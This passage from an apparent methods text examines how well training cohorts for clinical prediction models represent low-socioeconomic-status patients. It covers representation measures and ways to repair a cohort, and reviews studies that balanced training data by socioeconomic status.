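Using its chosen method of identifying low-SES patients, the network finds that they make up 12% of the 10,000 patients in its training cohort but 25% of the patients on whom staff will use the model. Most people would call that cohort unrepresentative, but researchers use "representative" for at least three aims, each with a different recruitment target.

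### What "representative" can mean

Sometimes representativeness means that each group's share of the cohort matches its share of the target population. For the network, that is 25% low-SES patients. Matching is the right aim for any figure that describes the patients as a whole, such as how many people the model will flag next month and how many nurses will be needed to call them, so it matters most for the test set. The network's 1,600 test patients include 400 low-SES patients, or 25%, so the average error rate across them is a fair estimate for the target population.

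Others take representativeness to mean groups of equal size. Equal groups suit comparisons because they let the network estimate each group's error rate with about the same precision. They are also a reasonable choice when the total number of patients is fixed, the groups are equally hard to learn, and the developers care equally about each group's error, whatever the group's size in the population.

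A model that has to work for everyone needs enough patients from each group to learn reliably. The number of patients in a group determines this, not the group's share of the cohort. On the network's learning curve, the low-SES error rate comes within 5 percentage points of its floor at about 2,700 low-SES patients and within 3 points at about 7,500.

A cohort can meet one of these aims without the other. If 1% of the target population is homeless, a perfectly matched cohort of 10,000 has 100 homeless patients, of whom perhaps 25 return to hospital, too few for a model to learn much from. If the network added 20,000 higher-SES patients, the low-SES share would fall from 12% to 4%, but the model would have as many low-SES patients to learn from as before. It might serve them slightly worse if it were too simple to fit both groups, but the drop in share would greatly exaggerate the harm.

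### Defining the target population

None of these aims makes sense until the network has defined the model's target population. A usable definition names the patients, the event, the places and the period. For the readmission model, the target population might be every adult discharged alive from any of the network's hospitals in the two years after launch, except those going to a hospice. The network can then estimate each group's share of that population from its most recent discharges. Census figures for the surrounding counties would give the wrong shares, because hospital patients are older, sicker and often poorer than other residents.

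The training cohort is usually a narrower group, made up of past patients whose records passed a series of filters. Developers may have dropped people with short histories, or used only the hospitals whose record systems were easy to connect. Research cohorts are filtered further because people have to volunteer. *Decentralized subject recruitment for a prospective community surveillance system* (Takahashi, Wi and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier genetics study in the Mayo Clinic's home region in which 58% of participants had a bachelor's degree, compared with 15% of people in the surrounding counties.

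Even a complete file of a hospital's patients may not be the right target population. The network might open a clinic in a poorer district or sell the model to another hospital, and some people stay away because they can't pay. If the network defines its target as the patients it already sees, it leaves these people out of both the cohort and the population used to check it, so the cohort looks representative. This matters more for a model that selects people to invite for cancer screening than for a readmission model, which scores only people who have already been in hospital.

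### Measuring the mismatch

The simplest measure is the representation ratio:

representation ratio = group's share of the cohort ÷ group's share of the target population

For low-SES patients the ratio is 12% ÷ 25%, or 0.48, so their share of the cohort is just under half their share of the target. For higher-SES patients it is 88% ÷ 75%, or 1.17. The ratio is easy to explain, but it works only for categories and doesn't show the size of the gap in percentage points. A group with 0.48% of the cohort and 1% of the target also has a ratio of 0.48, although the shortfall is only about half a percentage point.

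The standardised difference divides the gap between cohort and target by the spread of the variable. For a share, the formula is:

standardised difference = (p − q) ÷ √[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) ÷ 2]

Here p is the share in the cohort and q the share in the target. For the network, the standardised difference is −0.13 ÷ 0.383, or −0.34. Medical statisticians often treat a difference beyond 0.1 in either direction as worth attention. The measure also works for numerical variables. If the cohort's average age were 62, the target's 66 and the standard deviation 16 years, it would be −0.25. The standardised difference is more useful here than a significance test, because in a cohort of 10,000 patients even trivial differences are statistically significant.

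Both measures reduce a variable to one number, such as a share or an average, while a cohort can differ from its target anywhere in the range. Distances between whole distributions cover this. Suppose the network sorts patients into quarters by the value of their homes, and that each quarter makes up 25% of the target. Here are two possible cohorts, each with 12% in the lowest quarter:

| | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest | Total variation distance | Wasserstein distance |
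|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | | |
| Cohort A | 12% | 20% | 30% | 38% | 18 points | 0.44 quarters |
| Cohort B | 12% | 38% | 30% | 20% | 18 points | 0.18 quarters |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares. It is 18 percentage points for both cohorts, so 18% of the patients in each would have to be in a different quarter for the cohort to match. Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far they would have to move. In cohort B, most of the surplus patients are in the second quarter, next to the shortage. In cohort A, most are at the top, so its Wasserstein distance is more than twice as large. Cohort A has rich patients in place of the missing poor ones, which is probably the worse fault, but the representation ratio doesn't distinguish between the two cohorts.

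All these measures compare one variable at a time unless the network combines several. A simple model trained to guess whether a record comes from the cohort or from the target is a practical check on many variables together. An AUROC near 0.5 means the model can't tell them apart. A higher value means they differ somewhere, and the variables the model relies on show where. No measure can detect a mismatch in something that neither file records.

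### Combined categories

A cohort can look acceptable on two variables separately and fail badly on their combination. Suppose that 30% of the network's target population is rural and 10% is both rural and low-SES:

| Group | Target | Cohort | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-SES | 25% | 12% | 0.48 |
| Rural | 30% | 24% | 0.80 |
| Low-SES and rural | 10% | 2% | 0.20 |

The rural ratio looks tolerable only because the cohort includes many well-off rural patients. It has just 200 low-SES rural patients, and if a quarter of them return to hospital, the model has 50 readmissions to learn from. If one in ten of the 200 speaks little English, that leaves 20 patients and about five readmissions. Dividing the cohort by two levels of SES, rural or urban residence, five racial groups, three age bands and sex produces 120 cells, which average 83 patients each, and some are empty.

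The combinations matter because social disadvantages can compound. In Takahashi and colleagues' study, SES had a larger effect on who joined the cohort among racial and ethnic minority patients than among White patients, so filling a quota of minority participants could still leave out the poorest of them. No network can fill 120 cells, so each has to choose a few combinations in advance, preferably those with a known reason for worse records or worse care, and merge the rest. For the cells a network keeps, the number of patients who had the outcome is more informative than the ratio.

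### Dividing a fixed number of patients

If the network can afford records for only 10,000 patients, how many should be low-SES? Rolf and colleagues answered this with the formula that predicts a group's error from its own size and the size of the whole cohort. When the total is fixed, the part that depends on the whole cohort stays the same, and only the split matters. If the error of every group falls at the same rate p as its numbers grow, the split that gives the lowest average error across the target population is:

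group's best share ∝ (group's share of the target × σ²)^(1 ÷ (p + 1))

Here σ² measures how hard the group is to learn, and the shares must add up to 100%. Because of diminishing returns, the exponent is always below 1, which pulls the shares closer together. The thousandth patient from a group improves a model more than the eight-thousandth, so moving some places from the large group to the small one lowers the average error. Rolf and colleagues therefore find that small groups should often have more than their population share, even if the developer cares only about average performance.

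With p = 0.5, as in the network's curves, the exponent is two-thirds. For groups that are equally hard to learn, the best low-SES share is 0.25^(2/3) ÷ (0.25^(2/3) + 0.75^(2/3)), or 32.5%. If low-SES patients had twice the σ², it would be 43%. The network's learning curves give these balanced error rates for different splits of 10,000 patients:

| Low-SES share | Low-SES error | Higher-SES error | Average across the target |
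|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 25% | 27.7% | 20.2% | 22.1% |
| 32.5% | 27.1% | 20.4% | 22.0% |
| 50% | 26.2% | 20.9% | 22.2% |
| 90% | 25.2% | 25.4% | 25.4% |

Raising the low-SES share of the cohort from 25% to 50% lowers the low-SES error rate by 1.5 points and barely changes the average. A developer who wants better predictions for low-SES patients can therefore include them well above their population share with almost no effect on the average. The bottom row shows why the split is a poor way to equalise error rates. It would take a cohort that is about 90% low-SES, and most of the narrowing would come from worse predictions for higher-SES patients.

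Rolf and colleagues also found that weighting helped less than a better mix of real patients, and that more data sometimes made results worse. Their example was SONIC, a collection of skin images.

The formula needs a good estimate of each group's curve, which is hard to get. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to fit the same kind of curve but found that small changes in the data changed it greatly, so they used straight lines instead. Their results seriously challenge the idea that a group's share always matters.

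Researchers took models for chest X-rays, skin lesions, toxic online comments and handwritten digits, and retrained the last step of each on eleven datasets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. For the X-ray model, accuracy on older patients was the same whether the retraining data contained only older patients or none. For the skin model, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when the retraining data contained none of them. The researchers checked whether the groups that gained from a larger share had been rare in the earlier training data, had the worst predictions or had an unbalanced mix of outcomes. None of these consistently explained the difference.

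The best predictor was how differently the model represented the groups internally, in the lists of numbers it computes before its final decision. Alloula and colleagues measured this as the total variation distance between the two groups' lists, among patients with the same diagnosis. Where the distance was small, changing the groups' shares had little effect. They also proved that if two models share the same internal representation and the distance is at most ε, a group's accuracy can differ between the models by no more than 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. With ε of 0.01 and an overall difference of half a percentage point, changing the shares could raise or lower a group's accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

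In two large radiology models, balancing the retraining data by imaging procedure or camera view raised groups' average accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. None of these tests involved SES or ordinary hospital records, and the researchers changed the mix within a fixed total instead of adding patients. The distance is also hard to estimate in small groups, where estimates tend to be too high. Alloula and colleagues worry that people will use the finding as an excuse not to collect data from marginalised groups.

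The invented network can run the simpler version of this experiment before it spends anything. It can train its model on eleven cohorts of 1,200 patients, with the low-SES share rising from 0% to 100%, and measure how steeply the low-SES error rate falls. If the rate barely changes, replacing higher-SES patients with low-SES patients does little to improve the model for low-SES patients, so recruiting specifically by SES would be a poor use of money.

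### Ways to repair the cohort

Suppose the line is steep. The network then has five options. It makes sense to consider them in order, because only new sites and targeted recruitment bring in new patients. The other methods rearrange or imitate the patients it has. The learning curves predict these results for the simplest versions:

| Cohort | Low-SES patients | Higher-SES patients | Low-SES error | Higher-SES error | Gap |
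|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1,200 | 8,800 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0 points |
| Recruit to 25% | 2,933 | 8,800 | 27.3% | 20.0% | 7.3 points |
| Recruit to equal groups | 8,800 | 8,800 | 25.3% | 20.0% | 5.3 points |
| Delete to 25% | 1,200 | 3,600 | 30.0% | 21.5% | 8.5 points |
| Delete to equal groups | 1,200 | 1,200 | 30.0% | 24.7% | 5.3 points |

Reaching 25% takes about 1,730 more low-SES patients, not 1,300, because every new patient also enlarges the cohort. Equal groups take 7,600 more.

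#### New sites

Adding another hospital or clinic brings in many patients at once, including people who never visit the current hospitals. If 60% of the new site's patients are low-SES, the network needs about 3,700 new patients to reach 25% low-SES, but it needs 26,000 if only 30% are. Only sites with a high concentration of low-SES patients are therefore worth the effort.

Adding a site can also improve one kind of representation while worsening another. Takahashi and colleagues recruited at Mayo Clinic practices in the Midwest, Florida and Arizona. The Florida site had about six times the share of African American participants, but more than half of the participants in both Florida and Arizona came from the highest quarter of HOUSES scores, compared with 34% in the Midwest. Tan and colleagues found that adding patients from another hospital sometimes lowered a model's accuracy, so the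 network should test a small batch from any new site before committing to it.

#### Targeted recruitment

The alternative is to look for low-SES patients individually, for instance by inviting people from the lowest quarter of HOUSES scores. The study by Takahashi and colleagues is the best guide here to who would accept an invitation, although its purpose was to track a respiratory virus.

Between June and December 2022, the researchers invited 231,099 adults aged 18 to 64 who had a Mayo Clinic primary care clinician. They drew names at random, sent the invitations by email or post, collected consent remotely and had couriers pick up samples from participants' homes. The hope was that people who lacked transport or lived far from a research centre would find it easier to join. Only 9,286 people, or 4.0%, consented. Since almost everyone declined, the people who did not consent are a close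 stand-in for everyone invited, and the published shares allow a comparison using the measures above:

| Group | Consented | Did not consent | Ratio | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest HOUSES quarter | 16% | 20% | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Rural residents | 21.2% | 22.6% | 0.94 | −0.03 |
| Women | 71.4% | 54.4% | 1.31 | 0.36 |
| Everyone except non-Hispanic White people | 10.4% | 17.9% | 0.58 | −0.22 |
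| Two or more chronic conditions | 12.5% | 9.6% | 1.30 | 0.09 |

The shortage of low-SES participants is smaller than the imbalances by sex and race, and it probably began before invitations went out. About 25% of each county's homes should be in the lowest HOUSES quarter, yet only 20% of the people who declined lived in one. People with a Mayo Clinic doctor already seem to have been better off than their county's population as a whole.

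The most important result appears only when patients are separated by race and ethnicity. Among non-Hispanic White patients, the odds of consenting were 24% higher in the highest HOUSES quarter than in the lowest. They were 73% higher among all other patients combined and about double among Hispanic patients. The difference between non-Hispanic White patients and all others was unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.006). When the researchers compared six racial and ethnic groups separately, the pattern was no longer statistically significant, which they attribute to small numbers in some groups. They conclude that recruiters should address the varied barriers within minority groups instead of focusing only on how many minority participants they enrol.

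The study's figures imply that roughly 3.2% of the invited people in the lowest quarter consented, compared with 4.2% of the others. At the lower rate, the network would need to invite about 53,000 low-SES people to gain 1,730, and about 235,000 to gain 7,600. More people might consent if asked only for the use of their existing records, with no samples to give. But the study excluded people over 64, and many patients at risk of readmission are in that age group. The network should also expect the people who accept to differ from those who refuse, even within the low-SES group.

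#### Subsampling

Subsampling deletes records from the larger group. The network would have to delete the records of 5,200 higher-SES patients to reach 25% low-SES, or 7,600 to reach equal groups. The cohort would then pass any check of its group shares, but the gap in error rates would narrow only because the error rate for higher-SES patients would rise. The low-SES error rate would not improve. In the table, recruiting to equal groups leaves the same 5.3-point gap as deleting to equal groups, but recruiting narrows the gap by lowering the low-SES error rate.

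Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues point out in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* that balancing can remove large portions of a dataset and requires a group label for every training patient. They instead find and delete only the training examples that cause a model's mistakes on a small group. This might suit a hospital with many faulty or misleading records, but it would not help a network whose main problem is too few patients.

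#### Weighting

Weighting keeps every record but changes how much each one counts during training. Each patient's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the cohort, which is 0.25 ÷ 0.12 = 2.08 for low-SES patients and 0.75 ÷ 0.88 = 0.85 for the others. These weights restore the target's shares, so the 1,200 low-SES patients count as 2,500.

The weights add no patients, and they make estimates less precise because a few people count for a lot. Survey statisticians measure the loss with a formula named after Leslie Kish:

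effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

The weights sum to 10,000 and their squares to about 11,600, so the effective sample is 100,000,000 ÷ 11,600, or about 8,620. A weighted average from the 10,000 patients is roughly as precise as a plain average from 8,620. Weighting the groups equally, with weights of 4.17 and 0.57, would cut the effective sample to about 4,220. The problem is worse in small cells, because matching the target on low-SES rural patients would give each of those 200 people a weight of 5, so one person with an unusual history could noticeably shift the model.

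Weighting helps most when a simple model must fit two groups with different patterns, because the weights shift the fit towards the smaller group. A flexible model can fit each group separately, so weighting changes it less. Weighting doesn't make up for missing patients in either case. The 1,200 low-SES patients in the cohort are those whose records passed the filters. If the records of patients with unstable housing rarely passed, weighting only doubles the influence of the better-housed patients.

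#### Synthetic records

A developer can also train a model to generate synthetic patients resembling real ones and add them to the smaller group. Zhang and colleagues report that synthetic data has improved fairness and accuracy in medical image classification across sex and race. They consider it less effective than collecting real representative data and describe it as a way to address short-term gaps.

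The images probably gave the generators an advantage that the network wouldn't have. An image generator can learn what a collapsed lung looks like from one group and apply it to another. A generator trained on the network's 1,200 low-SES records would reproduce their missing visits and mislabelled readmissions. If the network tries this anyway, it should keep synthetic patients out of the test set and out of its reported count of low-SES patients in the cohort.

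### The All of Us programme

The United States has tried to build a national cohort partly by social criteria. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, launched the All of Us Research Program in 2018. The program collects volunteers' health records, survey answers and biological samples.

Its criteria came out of a review of the literature. *Diversity and inclusion for the All of Us research program* describes how the reviewers screened about 645 articles, selected 170 and consulted interested groups. Alongside racial and ethnic minorities, the programme chose to give priority to people with:

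- a household income at or below 200% of the federal poverty level
- less than a high school education or its equivalent
- inadequate access to medical care
- a physical or cognitive disability
- a home in a rural area

The list also includes people under 18 or over 65, people who are intersex, and sexual and gender minorities. The All of Us Research Program's *How does All of Us assess diversity?* explains that the income test takes account of household size. In practice it hasn't always done so, and *Modeling the impact of digital readiness in recruiting and sustaining underrepresented groups*, a study of recruitment at community health centres, gives the programme's income criterion as less than $25,000 a year. A family of four living on $40,000 would count as underrepresented under the poverty-level rule but not under the flat $25,000 limit.

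At those health centres, participants counted as underrepresented if they met any one of the definitions. Figures that use such a rule need careful reading. NIH (2026) announced that more than 645,000 participants, 86% of those in its latest data release, came from communities historically underrepresented in research. Its examples include older adults, women, people with disabilities and rural residents, but not people with low incomes or little schooling. A wealthy retired professor would count because of age. Women alone are half the population, so the share of all Americans who fit at least one of these descriptions must also be high, and calculating a representation ratio from the 86% requires that share. The 86% also doesn't show how many participants are poor. *Veteran participation in the All of Us Research Program* is more informative because it examines overlapping categories among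 the programme's veterans.

By late 2026 the programme had enrolled more than 888,000 people, and researchers could use data from over 747,000 of them, according to NIH's *Funding and Research Partnerships*. But its special funding under a 2016 law ended with the 2026 fiscal year. NIH expects $122 million from annual appropriations in fiscal 2027, nearly 80% less than in 2023, and says the cuts have already reduced enrolment and data collection and delayed a children's cohort. Other parts of NIH and two federal agencies contributed about $106 million in fiscal 2026, some of it to recruit specific populations, but this does not make up the loss.

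In June 2026 a coalition of universities, hospitals and patient groups asked Congress to restore the All of Us Research Program's funding to near its 2023 level of $541 million. Friends of All of Us Research Program warns in *Dedicated FY 2027 funding for the All of Us Research Program* (2026) that the $113.8 million then under discussion would pay for little beyond securing the data and preserving the samples. Programmes that recruit by social criteria depend on continued effort because the people they most need are among the least likely to volunteer.

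The existing data could still help a hospital. The coalition's letter mentions a model built with All of Us data that predicts readmission after sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. However, only about 482,000 of the 747,000 participants have linked health records, and few have complete social information. Acharya and Natarajan, in *Development and Validation of an Individual Socioeconomic Deprivation Index (ISDI)*, built a personal deprivation score from participants' survey answers about subjects such as income, schooling, housing, transport and insurance. Only 40,027 people had answered every question it needed. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers could see only the first three digits of their ZIP codes, which aren't enough to find someone's home or block group. The network could use All of Us to study how personal hardship relates to readmission, but it couldn't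 apply its own address-based definition of low SES to those patients. It would also have to test whether a model trained on volunteers from across the country worked for its own patients.

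## What happened when training data were balanced by socioeconomic status

The learning curves estimate how the invented network's errors would change if its cohort included more low-SES patients. Few researchers have tested this on real records by changing the SES mix of the training data. The most complete attempt is the Mayo Clinic dementia study, in which Liu and colleagues balanced two cohorts by SES and retrained four types of model on each.

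### The Mayo Clinic dementia study

Both cohorts came from Olmsted County, Minnesota. The smaller one (3,041 people) came from the Mayo Clinic Study of Aging, which recruits randomly chosen residents and gives them neurological and memory tests. A committee then decides who has dementia. The larger one (19,572 people) came from the Rochester Epidemiology Project, which links the county's medical records. In that cohort, the researchers counted a person as having dementia if their record contained a diagnosis code for it. In both cohorts, they chose people without dementia who were similar in age to those with it.

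The four models were a random forest, a logistic regression, a support vector machine (which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes) and Naïve Bayes (which treats each diagnosis as an independent piece of evidence). Each used diagnosis codes, age, sex and a marker for any year without a visit.

The researchers defined low SES by the national ADI, by the state ADI and, in the smaller cohort only, by HOUSES. The three definitions picked out rather different people:

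| Measure | Low-SES people in the smaller cohort | Of these, also low-SES by HOUSES |
|---|---|---|
| National ADI | 129 (4%) | 78 |
| State ADI | 774 (25%) | 261 |
| HOUSES | 652 (21%) | 652 |

Only 12% of the people classified as low-SES by HOUSES were also low-SES by the national ADI. That figure exaggerates the disagreement, because the national ADI classified only 129 people as low-SES. Even if all of them had also been low-SES by HOUSES, the overlap would have been only 20%. The state ADI's low-SES group was about the same size as that of HOUSES, which allows a fairer comparison, but agreement was still weak. The two groups shared 261 people, compared with about 166 expected by chance.

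Before balancing, the balanced error rate in the smaller cohort was higher for low-SES people on all three measures and with all four models. In the larger cohort, the gaps were only 1 to 3 percentage points, and Naïve Bayes made fewer errors for low-SES people when low SES was defined by the state ADI. None of the models was very accurate. The support vector machine's balanced error rate in the smaller cohort was about 46%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

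### What balancing changed

To balance the cohorts, Liu and colleagues used SMOTE-NC, an oversampling method that creates synthetic records. It takes a real patient from the small group, finds the most similar patients in that group (five in this study), and creates a new record with numerical values between the patient's and a neighbour's. For yes-or-no entries, it uses the most common value among the neighbours. The researchers kept the ratio of people with and without dementia the same and added no synthetic records to the test set.

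The number of synthetic records needed to balance the groups depends on the measure of socioeconomic status (SES). In the smaller cohort, about 456 of the training patients would have been low-SES by HOUSES, so making the groups equal would take about 1,200 synthetic records. By the national ADI, about 90 would have been low-SES, and making the groups equal would take more than 1,900.

The study reports each gap relative to the error rate of the higher-SES group. Under Naïve Bayes, for example, the rates were 39.3% for higher-SES and 46.2% for low-SES people by HOUSES. The gap is 6.9 points, or 17.6% of 39.3%. These are the relative gaps in the smaller cohort before and after the researchers balanced the training data on the same measure:

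| Model | HOUSES | State ADI | National ADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 8.1% → 2.2% | 30.3% → 3.9% | 8.4% → −5.8% |
| Logistic regression | 11.0% → 3.4% | 15.6% → 1.1% | 33.6% → −7.3% |
| Support vector machine | 3.6% → −0.9% | 1.8% → −0.3% | 6.9% → 3.5% |
| Naïve Bayes | 17.6% → 3.8% | 7.0% → −1.1% | 34.7% → 5.1% |

A minus sign means that the low-SES group had fewer errors than the higher-SES group. All twelve gaps narrowed, as did all eight in the larger cohort.

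The results were less consistent when the researchers balanced on one measure and checked the gap on another. The gap widened in seven of the 32 such comparisons across both cohorts. The largest changes involved the random forest and the national ADI. Balancing on HOUSES changed the gap by national ADI from 8.4% to 25.1%, and balancing on the state ADI changed it from 8.4% to −30.4%. (The study's text gives 30.37% for balancing on HOUSES, but its table lists that figure, with a minus sign, for balancing on the state ADI.)

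Liu and colleagues counted a gap as narrower whenever its size shrank, whichever group it favoured. When they balanced on the state ADI, the logistic regression's gap by national ADI went from 33.6% to −28.6%. This counts as an improvement under their rule, although the new gap was almost as large and favoured the other group.

Balancing often made the models slightly less accurate overall. The exception was balancing on HOUSES in the smaller cohort, which lowered the error rates of both groups for every model except the random forest. The researchers suggest that HOUSES may be a better basis for reducing bias than area measures. The evidence for this is limited, since HOUSES was available in only one cohort. For two of the four models, balancing on the state ADI also left smaller gaps by HOUSES than balancing on HOUSES did (2.0% against 2.2% for the random forest, and 0.2% against 3.4% for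 logistic regression).

### How reliable the dementia results are

Most of the largest changes involve the national ADI, where the samples were very small. The smaller cohort had 129 low-SES people by that measure, so the 30% test set would have had about 39, of whom 10 or 11 had dementia. If a model missed one more person with dementia, its false negative rate would rise by almost 10 points and its balanced error rate by about 5. Among men in this group, the random forest's balanced error rate had a 95% interval from 17% to 88%. Swings from 8% to 25% or −30% are therefore unsurprising, and they are weak evidence that balancing on one measure does harm on another.

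The larger cohort would have had about 330 low-SES test patients by the national ADI. Three gaps also widened in that cohort, but the largest increase, from 5.6% to 9.3% for logistic regression, corresponds to only about one percentage point of balanced error.

The study nevertheless marks nearly every difference between SES groups as statistically significant, including 35 of the 36 in the smaller cohort. Many of these results cannot be right. Among men, for example, the support vector machine's error rate was 44.2% for the higher-SES group and 45.3% for the low-SES group, as defined by the national ADI. The interval for the second figure ran from 12% to 67%, so its standard error was about 14 points. The 1.1-point difference is therefore indistinguishable from zero, although the study marks it as significant.

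The researchers probably found the 1.1-point difference significant because of how they ran the tests. They compared groups with t tests but do not state which values they used. If they treated the error rates from their 1,000 resamples of the test patients as 1,000 separate observations, the standard error would shrink by a factor of about 32, to under half a point, and the difference would be significant. The only difference they did not mark as significant was 0.06 points, which fits this explanation. But all the resamples come from the same few people, so drawing more adds no information about low-SES patients, and with enough resamples almost any difference would look significant.

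The published intervals for these gaps are wide. The random forest's gap by state ADI was 8.4 points, with an interval of roughly 0 to 17, and the Naïve Bayes gap by HOUSES was 6.9 points, with an interval of about −1 to 15. A gap is plausible, and the consistent direction across models supports it, but its size is very uncertain. Liu and colleagues also say that they did not test whether the narrowing after balancing was statistically significant. All 20 same-measure gaps narrowed, but they came from just two sets of test patients, so they are weaker evidence than 20 independent results would be.

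Under Naïve Bayes, the SES gap in the combined error rates came entirely from men. Low-SES men by HOUSES had an error rate of 57.1%, against 39.1% for higher-SES men, while the rates were 39.2% for low-SES women and 39.6% for higher-SES women. The researchers suggest that the ageing study may have attracted men with unusually good health knowledge and complete records. They report the effect of balancing only for both sexes together, so it is unclear whether low-SES men benefited.

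Both cohorts were at least 96% White and came from a single county, so the benefit of balancing may not carry over to places where poverty and race overlap more. Takahashi and colleagues' recruitment results suggest that the relationship between SES and who ends up in a cohort differs by race.

### Varying the low-SES share

The Mayo study compared one balanced cohort with one unbalanced cohort. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Fletcher, Nakeshimana and Olubeko, 2021) varied the socioeconomic mix of the training data in steps. The data covered about 300 people in Pune, India, some healthy and some with lung conditions. Three logistic regressions predicted asthma, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and allergic rhinitis from a questionnaire and a simple breathing test. Every participant had a full set of lung function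 tests and a diagnosis from an experienced chest physician, so the labels did not depend on who could afford to see a specialist.

The researchers set aside 58 test patients, half of them low-SES. They drew training cohorts of 140 patients from the rest, with 50%, 37.5%, 25% or 12.5% of each cohort low-SES, and repeated each draw 1,000 times. The 12.5% cohorts had only 17 or 18 low-SES patients each.

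Accuracy hardly changed for any of the three diseases. The models for asthma and allergic rhinitis served both groups about equally well throughout. The COPD model ranked higher-SES patients somewhat more accurately, even when the training cohort was evenly split. The only visible harm from including fewer low-SES patients was that the allergic rhinitis model's results varied more from one draw to the next, which Chen and colleagues call variance.

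To explain the COPD gap, the researchers looked at smoking, a major cause of the disease and an influential variable in the model. Most higher-SES participants did not smoke, while the low-SES group was about evenly split between smokers and non-smokers, and COPD is harder to predict in a mixed group. The comparison by sex supports this explanation, because none of the women smoked, about 55% of the men did, and the COPD model had an AUROC of 0.94 for women and 0.89 for men. Changing the proportions of men and women in the training data also made no difference to accuracy. The researchers narrowed the gap between the sexes by moving the classification threshold, which slightly reduced accuracy for women but gave both sexes similar error rates. Moving the threshold had a similar effect on the two SES groups.

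This is the cleanest test of whether the share of low-SES patients in the training cohort matters, and for these models it mostly didn't. The result may not generalise, for two reasons. A simple model with a few yes-or-no questions may need very few patients from each group, particularly if asthma symptoms are the same in rich and poor people. The 1,000 repeats also average out chance differences in who was in the training cohort, but not in who was in the test set. Only 47 participants had COPD, so a test set of 58 would contain about nine of them.

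### A model that did better for Medicaid patients

*Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* (Campbell, Bose and Masino, 2024) found better predictions for the smaller, poorer group, whereas balancing assumes that this group starts with worse ones. The researchers used records from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia to distinguish 4,777 children who had just become obese from 4,777 matched children with a healthy weight. The inputs were 70 diagnosis patterns, plus age, sex, race and insurance. About a third of the children had Medicaid or the related public insurance for children, which the researchers used as a stand-in for low SES.

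| Model type | AUROC, publicly insured children | AUROC, other children |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Neural network | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The researchers repeated the split into training and test patients 200 times. The difference of 0.04 to 0.05 was several times the typical variation between splits (0.01), so it is unlikely to be the result of one unusual split. Predictions were also better for Black children than for White children, although Black children made up only a quarter of the cohort.

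To look for the reason, Campbell and colleagues scrambled one input at a time and measured how much worse each model became. An earlier asthma diagnosis was the most useful input for three of the four models and the third most useful for logistic regression. Asthma is associated with obesity in children, and 47.5% of the children with that diagnosis were publicly insured, compared with 32.1% of the whole cohort. The researchers hypothesize that the models did better for poorer children because those children more often had the informative diagnoses, but they did not test this by retraining the models without the asthma input.

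The cohort may also have left out the children for whom the models would have done worst. Both children in each matched pair needed weight measurements at two visits, and about 90% of the original 49,694 pairs did not meet this requirement. If poor children with irregular care were more likely to be excluded, those who remained would have had unusually complete records. The study also reports only AUROC, so it does not show whether a single threshold would miss more children in one group than in the other.

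Other studies, including the childhood asthma study, found the more familiar pattern. *Primary care prediction of hip and knee replacement 1–5 years in advance* grouped patients by the UK's Index of Multiple Deprivation and reports worse predictions in more deprived areas, although joint replacements were more common there. Patients in less deprived areas had more visits and longer records. Both patterns may arise because a model predicts better for the group whose records contain the useful signals, which need not be the larger or richer group. The network should therefore measure its own gap before deciding which group to enlarge. In Philadelphia, balancing on the assumption that the model predicted poorly for publicly insured children could have widened a gap that already favoured them.

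### Adding a safety-net hospital

A developer can add records from a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay, instead of rebalancing its existing data. In a 2022 VentureBeat article, Hernandez-Boussard recounts a panel remark by Jinoos Yazdany, a San Francisco rheumatologist, about a model for rheumatoid arthritis. According to the article, the developers first used data from an affluent teaching hospital, and adding data from a local hospital with a more diverse population then improved predictions for everyone, including patients at the first hospital.

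The published study does not show this. Norgeot, Glicksberg and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of a Deep Learning Model Based on Electronic Health Record Data*, with Yazdany among them, trained a neural network to forecast whether a patient's arthritis would be under control at the next visit. They had 578 patients from the university hospital and 242 from Zuckerberg San Francisco General, the safety-net hospital. They tried three ways to serve the safety-net patients, testing each on the same 117 people:

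| Training data | AUROC at the safety-net hospital |
|---|---|
| 125 safety-net patients only | 0.62 |
| 578 university patients only | 0.74 |
| University patients, then further training on the 125 safety-net patients | 0.74 |

The university model's AUROC was 0.91 on the university's own test patients. At the safety-net hospital, adding local data to that model made no measurable difference, and training on local data alone gave the worst result. That ranking is uncertain because the intervals are wide (0.52 to 0.72 for the first row and 0.65 to 0.83 for the second). Norgeot and colleagues suspect that 125 patients were too few and that the network overfitted to them. They don't report whether safety-net data improved predictions at the university hospital.

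The remark may refer to later, unpublished work. But MDedge's *Mining EHRs with AI to Predict RA Outcomes*, which covered Yazdany's 2024 conference talk on the project, reported the same 0.91 and 0.74 and listed building models on more varied patient data as a next step. Until someone publishes the improved model, the story is not evidence that adding poorer patients helps everyone.

The two groups differed in more than income. The university patients had a median of 100 days between visits, against 180 at the safety-net hospital. Doctors had prescribed biologics, an expensive class of drugs, to 63% of the university patients and 29% of the safety-net patients. The hospitals also used different record systems. Any of these differences could explain the drop from 0.91 to 0.74, so the result can't isolate the effect of SES.

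### Pooling hospitals of different sizes

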